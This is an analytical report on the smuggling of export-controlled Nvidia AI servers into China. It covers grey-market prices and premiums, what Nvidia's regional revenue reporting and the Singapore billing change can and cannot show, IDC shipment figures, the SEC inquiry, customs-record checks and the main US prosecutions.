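The reported ratios of 2.5 and 6 are therefore based on similar Chinese prices but different American ones. The lower American prices are probably out of date. Two of Reuters' sources put the price at $550,000 in April, up from $500,000 a few months earlier, and a worldwide memory shortage has since made servers more expensive. The listings show what small resellers ask for a single machine, and a cloud company ordering a hundred would pay less. The executive who spoke to TMTPost put the price outside China at just under 5 million yuan, or about $750,000. The true American price is most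 likely between $600,000 and $770,000, which would make the Chinese price 4.3 to 5.5 times as high.

Two further adjustments would require data that nobody has. A server's price depends on its memory, storage and networking as well as its eight AI chips, but dealers' quotes rarely describe the other components. Mainland China also charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary goods arriving from Hong Kong, and at least some grey-market prices include it. If the December quotes do, removing the tax would lower $3.3 million to $2.9 million.

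Even with the same Chinese price and the same theory, estimates of the displacement share can differ by a factor of more than two, depending on the source used for the American price. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1 and no legal sales remain. A price ratio of 2.8 would then mean that 36% of the blocked purchases move to the grey market, while a ratio of 6.6 would mean that 15% do.

### Quotes and sales

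A man the Caijing reporters call Zhou Zijie flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen in August to broker B300 sales. He heard that someone with servers to sell was staying at a hotel, and when he went there that evening, forty or fifty people filled the lobby and the street. He asked around and found that they were all middlemen like him. He sold nothing in two months, and came closest to a deal with a seller who would sell one server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery.

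He had trouble with buyers too. One sent a forged bank statement, and another, who claimed to represent a local fire-protection association, stopped replying when asked to prove he had the money. Leiphone learned of three or four supposed sales in which the seller had no server and apparently wanted the buyer's paperwork to learn how much money and computing equipment important Chinese companies had. The New York Post couldn't verify the offers it found on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* includes a warning that many of those sellers may be middlemen or scammers. Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай* reports that Washington Post reporters saw RTX 5090 gaming cards and RTX 6000 Pro cards but could not confirm that anyone had a B300 server in stock.

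With so many intermediaries, dozens of sellers can offer the same server, each adding their own margin. The number of sellers is therefore a poor guide to how many B300s are for sale, and some of the highest quotes may be prices that nobody has paid.

Large buyers seem to pay less than headline prices. On 8 September a trader showed the Caijing reporters a contract for a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan, tax included, for delivery in four to eight weeks. Dealers were then asking over 15 million for a server in stock. A month earlier, the same trader's price for later delivery was about 9 million, while Leiphone's insiders were quoting 12 million for immediate delivery. Buyers willing to wait could save a quarter to a third. Compared with an American price of $550,000, the September contract price was 2.8 times as high and the in-stock price was 4.1 times as high.

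The discount compensates buyers for risk. Officials might seize the server on the way, or the seller might break the contract. As Zhou described it, a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, and by the time it arrives the going price is 13 million. The seller can sell it to someone else, pay the first buyer a 30% penalty, and still make 3.9 million yuan more than by keeping the original deal. According to Zhou, the servers offered for immediate sale were mostly ones that sellers had promised to somebody else. Contracts do little to prevent this, because a court is unlikely to enforce a deal in smuggled goods.

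Figures from actual transactions are rare, and they tend to be lower than the quotes. World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍* reports an allegation by Taiwanese prosecutors that one group made about $21 million by sending 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers, or about $284,000 a server. This is only one group's margin, so the total markup for the final buyers may have been much higher. Still, it is roughly what one would expect for the months between late 2025, when the gap between Chinese and American prices was about $70,000, and April 2026, when it was about $470,000. It is far below the gap of well over $2 million implied by the December quotes.

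### Smaller premiums in 2024 and 2025

Banned chips used to be priced much closer to American levels. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising Nvidia chips, some of whom offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*. The same year a trader showed the New York Times evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. That shipment provides one of the few prices that come from a transaction, at most $51,500 a chip, or $412,000 for eight.

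Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, began shipping in December 2024. A few months later distributors were selling eight-chip Blackwell servers in China for over $600,000, which ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* calls a premium over the world price without saying how large. The Financial Times had better evidence in July 2025, drawing on sales contracts and company filings as well as interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* gives the Financial Times' price for an eight-chip B200 server as 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% more than in the United States. Figures that Reuters' sources later gave for late 2025 imply that the newer B300 sold in China for only 1.1 times the American price. Even with the Financial Times' American price of $400,000, the lowest reported, the ratio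 is only 1.4.

Ratios between 1.1 and 1.5 are close to the 1.25 that Grunewald and Aird estimated for a smuggler who works through shell companies and charges just enough to break even. So in 2025 smugglers seem to have been able to get roughly as many servers as they could sell, and competition seems to have kept their prices near their costs. By late 2026 the price was far above any plausible cost of smuggling, and scarcity was producing large profits. According to the Caijing investigation, these went mostly to transit companies outside the mainland, which can obtain servers from approved Nvidia customers, and seldom to individual brokers like Zhou.

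The H200 premium of January 2026 reflected Beijing's restrictions more than Washington's, although articles often list it with the other premiums. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, but Chinese customs officers were holding the chips at the border, so buyers turned to the grey market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, the South China Morning Post reported that resellers were asking about $330,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, 50% above the official list price for China. The implied list price of $220,000 is a Chinese price, so it can't be used to calculate the usual price ratio.

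### What drove the price up in 2026

Traders mostly attribute the price rise to enforcement. Reuters' sources said prices had been climbing since the start of the year but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure, after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March. Traders who spoke to the Financial Times, quoted in World Journal's *Nvidia AI晶片在中國黑市價格翻倍 B300飆到800萬人民幣 需求仍強勁*, said that investigations in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia had closed off routes and made the business riskier for middlemen. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but a general shortage could also have raised prices. In December, one Shenzhen reseller had long had no B300 servers to sell or rent out, and two resellers said that delivery took several weeks or longer.

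But demand rose in the same months. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, reported that their models processed up to six or seven times as much text in February and March as in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Reuters. In August, Leiphone reported that one large technology company in eastern China wanted perhaps 10,000 or more B300 machines, and was telling some suppliers to serve it first and limit their sales to a rival. In a market this thin, one such buyer could move the price alone. The customs hold on the H200 pushed more buyers towards smuggled chips.

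Memory costs can explain only a small part of the rise, because they also affect American buyers. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by 10% in America and 75% in China. Even if the American price has since reached $770,000, it has risen by about half in a year, while the Chinese price has risen more than fivefold over the same period.

The remote-access rule of 16 November can't be the main cause of the price rise either. A week before BIS announced it, a B300 server already cost $2.8 million, so about four-fifths of the year's rise had already happened. Chinese companies may have been acting in anticipation of the rule, since Nvidia was already setting its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. The rule and the subsequent freeze on server shipments to Southeast Asia may well have added the last few hundred thousand dollars. Sellers in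 Huaqiangbei blamed both tighter American controls and uncertainty over who would run Nvidia.

Older and smaller equipment has also become more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports from Financial Times interviews that a server with A100 chips rose from about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan ($88,000) in June. The RTX 6000 Pro, a single card popular with start-ups, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. These are again traders' quotes, and the later figures are the top of a range. Yet the A100 server roughly tripled in price while the B300 server only doubled. Arresting people who smuggle B300s doesn't reduce the number of A100s already in China, many of which arrived legally before October 2022, so A100 prices must have risen because more people wanted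 them. The traders said customers who couldn't get newer chips were buying A100s and modified gaming cards instead. A cut in the supply of B300s, an AI boom, or both could have caused this extra demand.

The dollar price of a B300 server is now 5.8 times what it was a year earlier. If smugglers are delivering as many servers as they were then, growth in demand has to explain the whole rise. With a price elasticity of 1, the number of servers that Chinese buyers would take at any given price would have to be 5.8 times as large. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would have to be 2.4 times as large, and with 1.5, 14 times. Growth of 2.4 times is easy to believe in a year when some developers' usage grew sixfold in three months. So unless buyers are quite sensitive to price, the price series is compatible with a steady or even growing flow of smuggled servers. The starting point is also a poor basis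 for comparison, because Nvidia only began shipping the B300 in September 2025, and hardly anyone could have been smuggling it in quantity by the end of that year.

The reports of empty shelves make it more likely than not that supply fell relative to demand. But they come from very few people, and dealers benefit from telling customers that stock is short.

### Why a high price need not mean a lot of smuggling

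The grey-market premium seems to rise as smuggled chips become scarcer, although news reports often treat a high price as a sign that smuggling is thriving. In July 2025 the premium was only about 50%, and the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of banned chips had entered China in three months. At the end of 2026 the premium was several times larger, and resellers were recommending five-year-old A100s.

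A low premium can also mean that few people want the chips. The grey market went quiet in July 2025 after Nvidia announced that Washington would soon license the H20, although smuggling had not become any harder. Some buyers had evidently bought smuggled chips only because they could not get legal ones.

The grey-market price is a poor guide to how many servers are sold. Suppose, for illustration, that the price elasticity of demand is 1 and Chinese buyers would take 1,500 servers a month at the American price. At 1.5 times that price, they buy 1,000. If they would take only 450 at the American price, they buy 300 at the same grey-market price. If an AI boom raises demand at the American price to 6,000, they buy 1,000 even at six times that price.

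Some of the demand for servers sold in Shenzhen comes from outside China. One seller told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years. Nobody has said what share of the trade such sales make up.

### Rents inside China

The purchase price of a server may partly reflect speculation, because the buyer may hope to resell it at a profit. A machine bought for 4 million yuan at the start of 2026 would have fetched several times as much by the end of the year. An investor in a data centre told the Caijing reporters that her greatest regret in life was not having bought more Nvidia servers when they were cheap. Rents are better evidence of what the computing power is worth to the people using it, because renters cannot resell the servers.

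In 2024 Chinese data centres rented out a server with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Rents that low suggest the controls had not made A100s scarce in China at that time. Tom's Hardware attributes the discount to an abundance of smuggled chips. By June 2026, a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rental rates matched or exceeded American ones. This change is probably the best price evidence that computing power has become scarcer in China, since it doesn't depend on a guess at the American price of a server. But an AI boom also raises rents, so the same doubt about causes applies.

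Rents for the B300 have not kept pace with its purchase price. In April the highest rate Reuters heard was 190,000 yuan a month for a server on a one-year contract, or about $4.75 an hour for each chip. At that rate, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan for the server would have needed 37 months to recover the price, before paying for electricity. An owner who pays 22 million yuan would have to charge almost 600,000 yuan a month to recover the price in the same time. No reported rent is close to that, and the one reseller who described the recent trend said B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November.

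Freedom Bunker calculates that the 22 million yuan price of one server in China would rent an equivalent one in the United States for more than six years, at the American rate of $7.19 an hour for each chip. That is probably longer than the chips' useful life. The article concludes that nobody would buy on those terms unless the alternative was to have no computing power at all. But buyers who expect the price to keep rising would also accept them, and so would those who can't let their data leave the country. Very few people may also be buying at that price.

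### Buyers who drop out

Traders describe losing customers. In April, when a server cost 7 million yuan, some companies told Reuters' sources that they could no longer afford to buy and were looking to rent. By December, resellers were telling the South China Morning Post that clients were increasingly leasing. Zhou had expected servers to be hard to find, but his backer told him to look for customers instead, and he was surprised at how hard they were to find.

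So demand for smuggled servers falls as the price rises, which rules out an elasticity of zero. No trader has estimated how much it falls. A customer who rents from a Chinese data centre instead of buying a server may still be using a smuggled chip, so a count of server sales could overstate the fall in demand for smuggled chips.

Wu, the trader in Huaqiangbei, said that tighter supply raises the price, but that demand becomes very low past a certain point, which is bad for business. If he is right, the elasticity rises above 1 at some price, and further price increases reduce dealers' combined revenue. Another trader, who spoke to the New York Post in late November, evidently thought prices were still some way below that point. He expected a server to cost $4.5 million within two months and said friends in the business were making $15 million a month.

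## What Nvidia's accounts and market statistics show

Prices show how badly some Chinese buyers want a banned server, but not how many they get. Nvidia has to tell investors how much it earns in each region, but those figures are based on where its customers are, and the chips are often somewhere else. Critics of the controls can cite soaring sales in Singapore as evidence of smuggling, and defenders can cite falling sales in China as evidence that the ban works, but both inferences wrongly assume that the figures show where the chips go.

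### Revenue from Chinese customers

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is nearly the same as calendar 2025. *Segment Information*, part of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026, lists revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, as $12.3 billion in fiscal 2024, $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. The quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August continues the series, and subtracting one reported total from another gives revenue for the periods in between.

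| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Nvidia's total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $12.33bn | $60.9bn | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $25.05bn | $130.5bn | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.68bn | $215.9bn | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.66bn | $44.1bn | 22% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $3.99bn | $46.7bn | 9% |
| Half-year to January 2026 | $6.03bn | $125.1bn | 5% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.55bn | $81.6bn | 6% |
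| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.88bn | $96.2bn | 8% |

Fiscal 2025 was the first full year under the stricter rules of October 2023, yet revenue from Chinese customers doubled. Revenue from other customers also doubled, so the Chinese share hardly changed.

The fall came when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20. Revenue from Chinese customers dropped by $5.7 billion between the quarter to April 2025 and the following quarter. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the earlier quarter in its May results (Nvidia, 2025) and none to China-based customers for the later one in its August results (Nvidia, 2025). If Chinese customers bought all the H20s sold in the earlier quarter, the loss of those sales accounts for about four-fifths of the drop.

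The 2026 figures are harder to explain. In the quarter to July, revenue from Chinese customers almost doubled from a year earlier, even though Beijing was limiting H200 imports and Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what its US licences allowed.

### What the China figure contains

Nvidia publishes revenue by region and revenue by product in separate tables, so outsiders can't tell exactly what Chinese customers bought, but a rough check is possible for the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia reports that shipments to China of Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion or so from Chinese customers was almost certainly for something other than these shipments.

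Some of it was for gaming computers, workstations and cars. But Nvidia's revenue from everything outside data centres was only $7.2 billion worldwide that quarter. If Chinese customers accounted for half of that, they also bought at least $3.4 billion of data-centre products other than Hopper chips. Some of these may have been networking equipment, of which Nvidia sold $31 billion worldwide in fiscal 2026. They may also have included parts that manufacturers with Chinese headquarters build into machines for customers abroad.

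The figure counts only direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia itself. These are makers of servers and graphics cards, distributors, and some large cloud companies and AI developers. A Hong Kong company that makes graphics cards counts as a Chinese customer even if it sells every card in Germany. A Chinese internet company that buys its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer is an indirect customer, so Nvidia books the chips in those servers as Taiwanese revenue, even when the chips are legal and go straight to Shanghai.

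So the China figure includes much revenue unrelated to AI in China, and leaves out sales of an unknown number of AI chips that Chinese companies use. It fell when the United States blocked the H20, because Nvidia lost a large product line at once. It would be much less useful for detecting a gradual shift from direct purchases to smuggling or renting.

### Why Singapore disappeared from the table

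Through the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sorted its revenue by customers' billing addresses, and Singapore looked like one of its biggest markets. IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'* reports that revenue billed there rose from $6.8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, or 18% of the total. For the quarter to July 2025 it was $10.2 billion, or 22%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties*. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia sorted revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead, recalculated earlier years, and no longer listed Singapore separately.

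Nvidia had long maintained that the old figure was misleading. NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025) quotes Nvidia's explanation, from its annual report, that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing". Less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue came from products shipped to Singapore. A Singaporean minister put physical deliveries at under 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe*. Nvidia also reported that orders by US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the revenue it billed to Singapore for export-controlled data-centre products in the quarter to July 2025.

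The two methods overlap for some periods, so part of this account can be checked. In the table, "Other" means every country except the United States, Taiwan and China.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, by billing address | $23.7bn | $10.2bn |
| "Other", by headquarters | $4.4bn | $1.0bn |
| United States, by billing address | $61.3bn | $23.5bn |
| United States, by headquarters | $77.5bn | $32.9bn |

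Customers with headquarters in Singapore must fall under "Other", so they accounted for at most $1.0 billion in the quarter to July 2025. At least $9.2 billion of the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore therefore came from companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China. The new method also added $9.4 billion to the American line, about what we would expect if most of the companies using Singapore addresses were American. This match makes Nvidia's explanation of the billing figures quite believable, but it isn't proof, because other customers changed lines at the same time.

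The 99% figure doesn't show where the chips went. Nvidia counts server makers as direct customers, so an order from an American server maker would presumably count towards the 99% even if the finished server was for a company in Malaysia. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for suspected diversion, bought nearly $12 billion of Nvidia's chips between March 2024 and June 2025, according to a letter from two senators described in News' *US senators press Nvidia CEO over Singapore sales reporting, China chip diversion* (2026). Nvidia's "Other" category totals only $6.4 billion for a slightly longer period, so Nvidia must have booked at least $5.5 billion of those purchases under the United States, Taiwan or China, most likely because Megaspeed bought through server makers.

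Articles about the change often repeat that Singapore had reached "almost half" of Nvidia's revenue by then. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's accounting is focus of US SEC investigation, sources say* (2026) attributes this figure to the Financial Times, and IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026) adds that it came from company accounts. It is more than twice the last share Nvidia published, 22%. The accounts may be those of Nvidia's own subsidiary in Singapore, in which case they would measure what Nvidia sold from Singapore rather than what customers paid for from there. The 22% is the safer figure for the share of revenue billed to Singapore.

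### Disputes over the motive for the change

The timing looks bad for Nvidia. Investigators asked it for records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. Nvidia's first report without a Singapore line covered the quarter to October. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren wrote in December 2026 that Nvidia may have wanted to hide the extent of its ties to Megaspeed from investors. According to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*, Shivaram Rajgopal, a professor of accounting at Columbia Business School, thinks it's impossible to tell from public information whether the change had anything to do with export controls.

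IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the change before the Senate Banking Committee, saying it was more helpful for shareholders to know where the chips were going than where customers handled billing. But the new table doesn't show where chips go either. Nvidia warns in its filings that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the direct customer's headquarters.

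When a senator cited Singapore's 22% share, Huang replied, "It has never been 22 percent." Nvidia's table showed a 22% share for Singapore by billing address, but Huang was right if he meant the share of chips that Nvidia delivered there.

### How Nvidia would book a smuggled server

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer buys eight B300 chips and the boards that connect them for $350,000, and has Nvidia send the invoice to its own Singapore office. The manufacturer builds them into a server and sells it for $550,000 to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, which secretly sends it on to Shenzhen. A dealer there sells it to an AI start-up for $3.3 million.

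Nvidia would report $350,000 of revenue from Singapore under the old method and from Taiwan under the new one. Neither method would show any of it under China. About nine-tenths of what the start-up paid would not appear in Nvidia's accounts at all, because that money went to the manufacturer, the diverter and the dealers.

The table shows how the two methods would classify this sale and some others, all invented.

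| Transaction | By billing address | By headquarters | Where the chips are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese manufacturer with a Singapore invoice; a Malaysian buyer diverts the server | Singapore | Taiwan | China |
| American cloud company with a Singapore invoice | Singapore | United States | Texas |
| American server maker supplies a Malaysian data centre, which rents to a Beijing developer | United States | United States | Malaysia, by a Chinese company |
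| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company buys licensed chips for Shanghai | Singapore | China | China |
| Hong Kong card maker sells gaming cards abroad | China | China | Germany |

The old method records the first two sales identically, although one supplies a smuggler and the other a data centre in Texas. The new method separates them, but it puts the smuggled server on the same line as the tens of thousands of servers that Taiwanese manufacturers build for American companies.

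Nvidia's revenue from China can therefore fall while Chinese use of its chips grows. Suppose Chinese companies buy $10 billion of chips directly in one year. The next year they buy only $4 billion directly, but they get another $3 billion worth from smugglers and rent $5 billion worth abroad. Nvidia's China revenue has fallen by 60%, but the value of the chips these companies can use has risen by 20%.

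High billing in Singapore is equally weak evidence of smuggling. If an American cloud company moved its purchasing office there from California, the revenue billed to Singapore could rise by billions of dollars even if every chip still went to the same place. Still, the growth gave investigators a reason to look. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. investigates whether DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia AI GPUs via Singapore* notes that Singapore's share of revenue rose from 9% to 22% in the two years after the first controls. In fiscal 2025, revenue billed there grew by 247%, while revenue from customers with American headquarters grew by 146%. Growth in sales to American companies therefore explains much of the rise, but not all of it. The rest could come from American companies moving their invoicing to Singapore, sales to companies that later diverted the chips, or both. The accounts don't show how much each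 contributed.

Smuggled chips would now be easiest to miss in Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan. Revenue from customers with Taiwanese headquarters tripled in a year to $27.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Head Topics' *Nvidia Delays 10-Q Amid Board Probe of CEO Huang* gives $30.3 billion for the next quarter. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves at most about $10 billion for the rest of the world. The estimate relies partly on purchase orders and other sales information. A smuggler gives the manufacturer the name of a plausible data centre, so Nvidia would probably attribute the diverted server to that data centre's country.

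### "Practically zero" and 34%

Huang has described Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as practically zero, but the research firm IDC puts it at 34%. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips among about 2 million AI accelerators (GPUs and other chips for training or running AI models) shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

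Huang's description fits Nvidia's current, direct and lawful sales of its main data-centre chips. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Hopper shipments to China were under 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, and that Nvidia is "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China" in its forecast for the quarter to January. IDC counts chips arriving in the Chinese market, whoever sold them. It didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included smuggled B200s and B300s.

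Nvidia's accounts show that few of the 678,000 can have been licensed H200s. At the Chinese list price of about $27,500 a chip, Hopper shipments worth less than $0.9 billion would amount to at most 32,000 H200s in the quarter. At a third of that price, they would still amount to fewer than 100,000. Unless Nvidia shipped far more Hopper chips in the previous quarter, most of IDC's total must be something else. It could include workstation cards that start-ups use for AI, older chips that distributors already had in stock, chips in other manufacturers' servers, and smuggled chips. IDC attributed a fall in GPU shipments to limited supplies of chips eligible for sale in mainland China, which is weak evidence that it was mainly tracking lawful products.

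IDC may have left out smuggled chips altogether, so 678,000 can't be used as an estimate of smuggling, or even as a ceiling on it. The number also gives little idea of computing capacity, which would be about 95,000 H100e if every chip was an H20 and about 2.3 million if every chip was a B300.

IDC's figures and Nvidia's revenue also show different trends. In IDC's figures, Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from the first half of 2025, while Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by only 9% over nearly the same period. A fall in sales of cheap chips could reduce shipments faster than revenue, but the two sources cover such different goods that there is no reason to expect them to agree.

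IDC's figures are more informative about Nvidia's rivals. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and reached a 28% share. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% and Cambricon 5%. Shipments of GPUs of all brands fell by 26%, while shipments of other accelerators, nearly all from Chinese companies, rose by almost 80%. These changes imply that total accelerator shipments rose by about 5%, even though Nvidia shipped roughly half a million fewer. Chinese buyers replaced many Nvidia chips with domestic ones, but chip counts don't measure how much computing power they lost by switching.

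### The late report and the SEC inquiry

On 4 December 2026 Nvidia told the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that its report for the quarter to 25 October would be late. It intends to file by 9 December. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses* reports that Nvidia had filed a quarterly report late only once before, in 2006. Nvidia had already published its main results on 17 November, including revenue of $115.8 billion.

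The company disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, meaning gaps serious enough that a major accounting error could go unnoticed. It said senior managers had failed to report personal relationships that company policy required them to disclose, and it described weaknesses in how information reached the people responsible for the accounts. The board is investigating, among other things, whether Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive led to breaches of US law or company policy.

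According to *Nvidia Aktie* (2026), which goes through the notice in detail, investors should no longer rely on Nvidia's statements that its controls were effective, or on the auditor's report on those controls. The auditor has not withdrawn its approval of the accounts themselves, although some coverage implies that it has. Nvidia maintains that the control weaknesses caused no errors in its published financial statements, so the revenue figures stand for now. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia delays quarterly filing as board probes CEO Huang, export-control practices*, thought the delay most likely reflected new disclosures after Huang's testimony, and that a restatement of earlier results would worry investors more.

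Nvidia said in the notice that it is "re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules and for any effect on its accounts, according to The National's *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (2026). It hasn't disclosed how many shipments are involved or whether any of the chips reached China. Even if the review finds diversion, Nvidia would probably still report the revenue under Taiwan.

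The SEC's own inquiry is harder to interpret and adds almost nothing to the evidence on how many chips reached China. Two people briefed on it told Reuters that enforcement staff are examining possible accounting issues, but Reuters couldn't establish when the inquiry began or which issues it covers. Business Today describes a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures, particularly about Asia, misled investors. Khaleej Times' *US investigates Nvidia accounting practices amid deepening turmoil* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Nobody outside the SEC seems to know whether it includes the change that removed Singapore.

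Congress has asked for more useful information. Wyden and Warren want customer lists and final shipping destinations by 14 December, and Huang promised the Banking Committee's chairman an accounting of revenue and chip shipments for Southeast Asia. In 2025 a House committee requested the names of all customers in China and Southeast Asia that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. Such lists would show which companies to visit. But they would record declared destinations, so a server that a Malaysian firm diverts after delivery would still appear as a delivery to Malaysia.

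### What customs records can reveal

Customs records track goods, so they can show movements that Nvidia's accounts, which are based on invoices, can't. Every lawful shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Researchers look for smuggling by comparing the two.

Suppose Taiwan records $1 billion of servers leaving for Malaysia, but Malaysia records only $700 million arriving. Someone may have redirected the other $300 million on the way. If both countries record $1 billion, the servers reached Malaysia, and the next step is to compare Malaysia's exports with the imports recorded by Hong Kong and mainland China.

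In studies of tariff evasion, it is usually importers who lie, to the country that charges the tariff, so recorded imports are too low. With AI servers the exporter has more reason to lie, because the American rules, and increasingly the authorities in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, penalise whoever sends the servers on. The Chinese buyer may be willing to declare them, particularly if it wants a proper tax invoice. Hidden shipments would then make China's recorded imports higher than the exports to China that its neighbours record. When Beijing itself restricts a chip, as it did with the H200, the importer also has a reason to hide it, and the gap may disappear.

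Such gaps also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can be counted in different years. Many countries record imports by where the goods were made, so China could count a Taiwanese server that came through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan. Customs categories also group AI servers with ordinary ones, and a smuggler can declare a $500,000 server as cheap computer parts. A sudden gap on one route after a rule change would be much better evidence of smuggling than a gap that has existed for years.

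Another check compares a country's imports with its data centres. If Malaysia imported $10 billion of AI servers and recorded few exports, but its data centres had room and electricity for only $6 billion worth, up to $4 billion would be unaccounted for. Some of those servers could be in storage until a new data centre opens. With a reliable count of installed servers, this comparison can detect diversion even when all the customs forms agree. Neither method can detect remote access, because those servers arrive in Malaysia and stay there.

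## What court cases, purchase records and inspections show

Criminal investigators can sometimes trace a particular server from the factory to a buyer in China, which can't be done from Nvidia's accounts. Researchers have also found records of banned chips in Chinese tenders, customs databases and loan documents. This evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that smuggling happens and identifies some of the routes and buyers. But it covers an unknown fraction of the trade, and much of it consists of accusations that no court has tested.

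### The American prosecutions

An indictment or criminal complaint sets out what prosecutors think they can prove. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, because the defendant admits the offence, but it proves nothing against anyone else. The table lists the main American cases, and none of its figures comes from a trial.

| Case | Period of the alleged conduct | Quantity | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
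| Earthmade Computer, California | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300m of servers sent to China | Indictment; owner arrested 1 October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | From May 2023 | Orders for 1,250 servers, all of which failed | Charges, March 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100s sent to China; police stopped two more shipments | Indictment of four people, November 2025 |
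| Supermicro employees | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5bn of servers bought, at least $510m of them sent to China | Indictment of three people, March 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160m of chips exported or nearly exported | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner, October 2025; charges against two others |

In one more case, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) dates the alleged exports from October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025. The six cases involve sixteen people and one company, which matches the official count of 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (Legal 500, 2026) takes that count from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

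By far the largest case concerns the American server maker Supermicro. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

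Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the government expressly says that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling volumes by the research group Epoch AI, quotes another passage of the indictment, which alleges that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, for example, reported for Reuters that the defendants had allegedly helped smuggle at least that much. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, "most" would mean more than 40,000 chips, and $510 million would buy about 16,000, a fifth as many as the full $2.5 billion.

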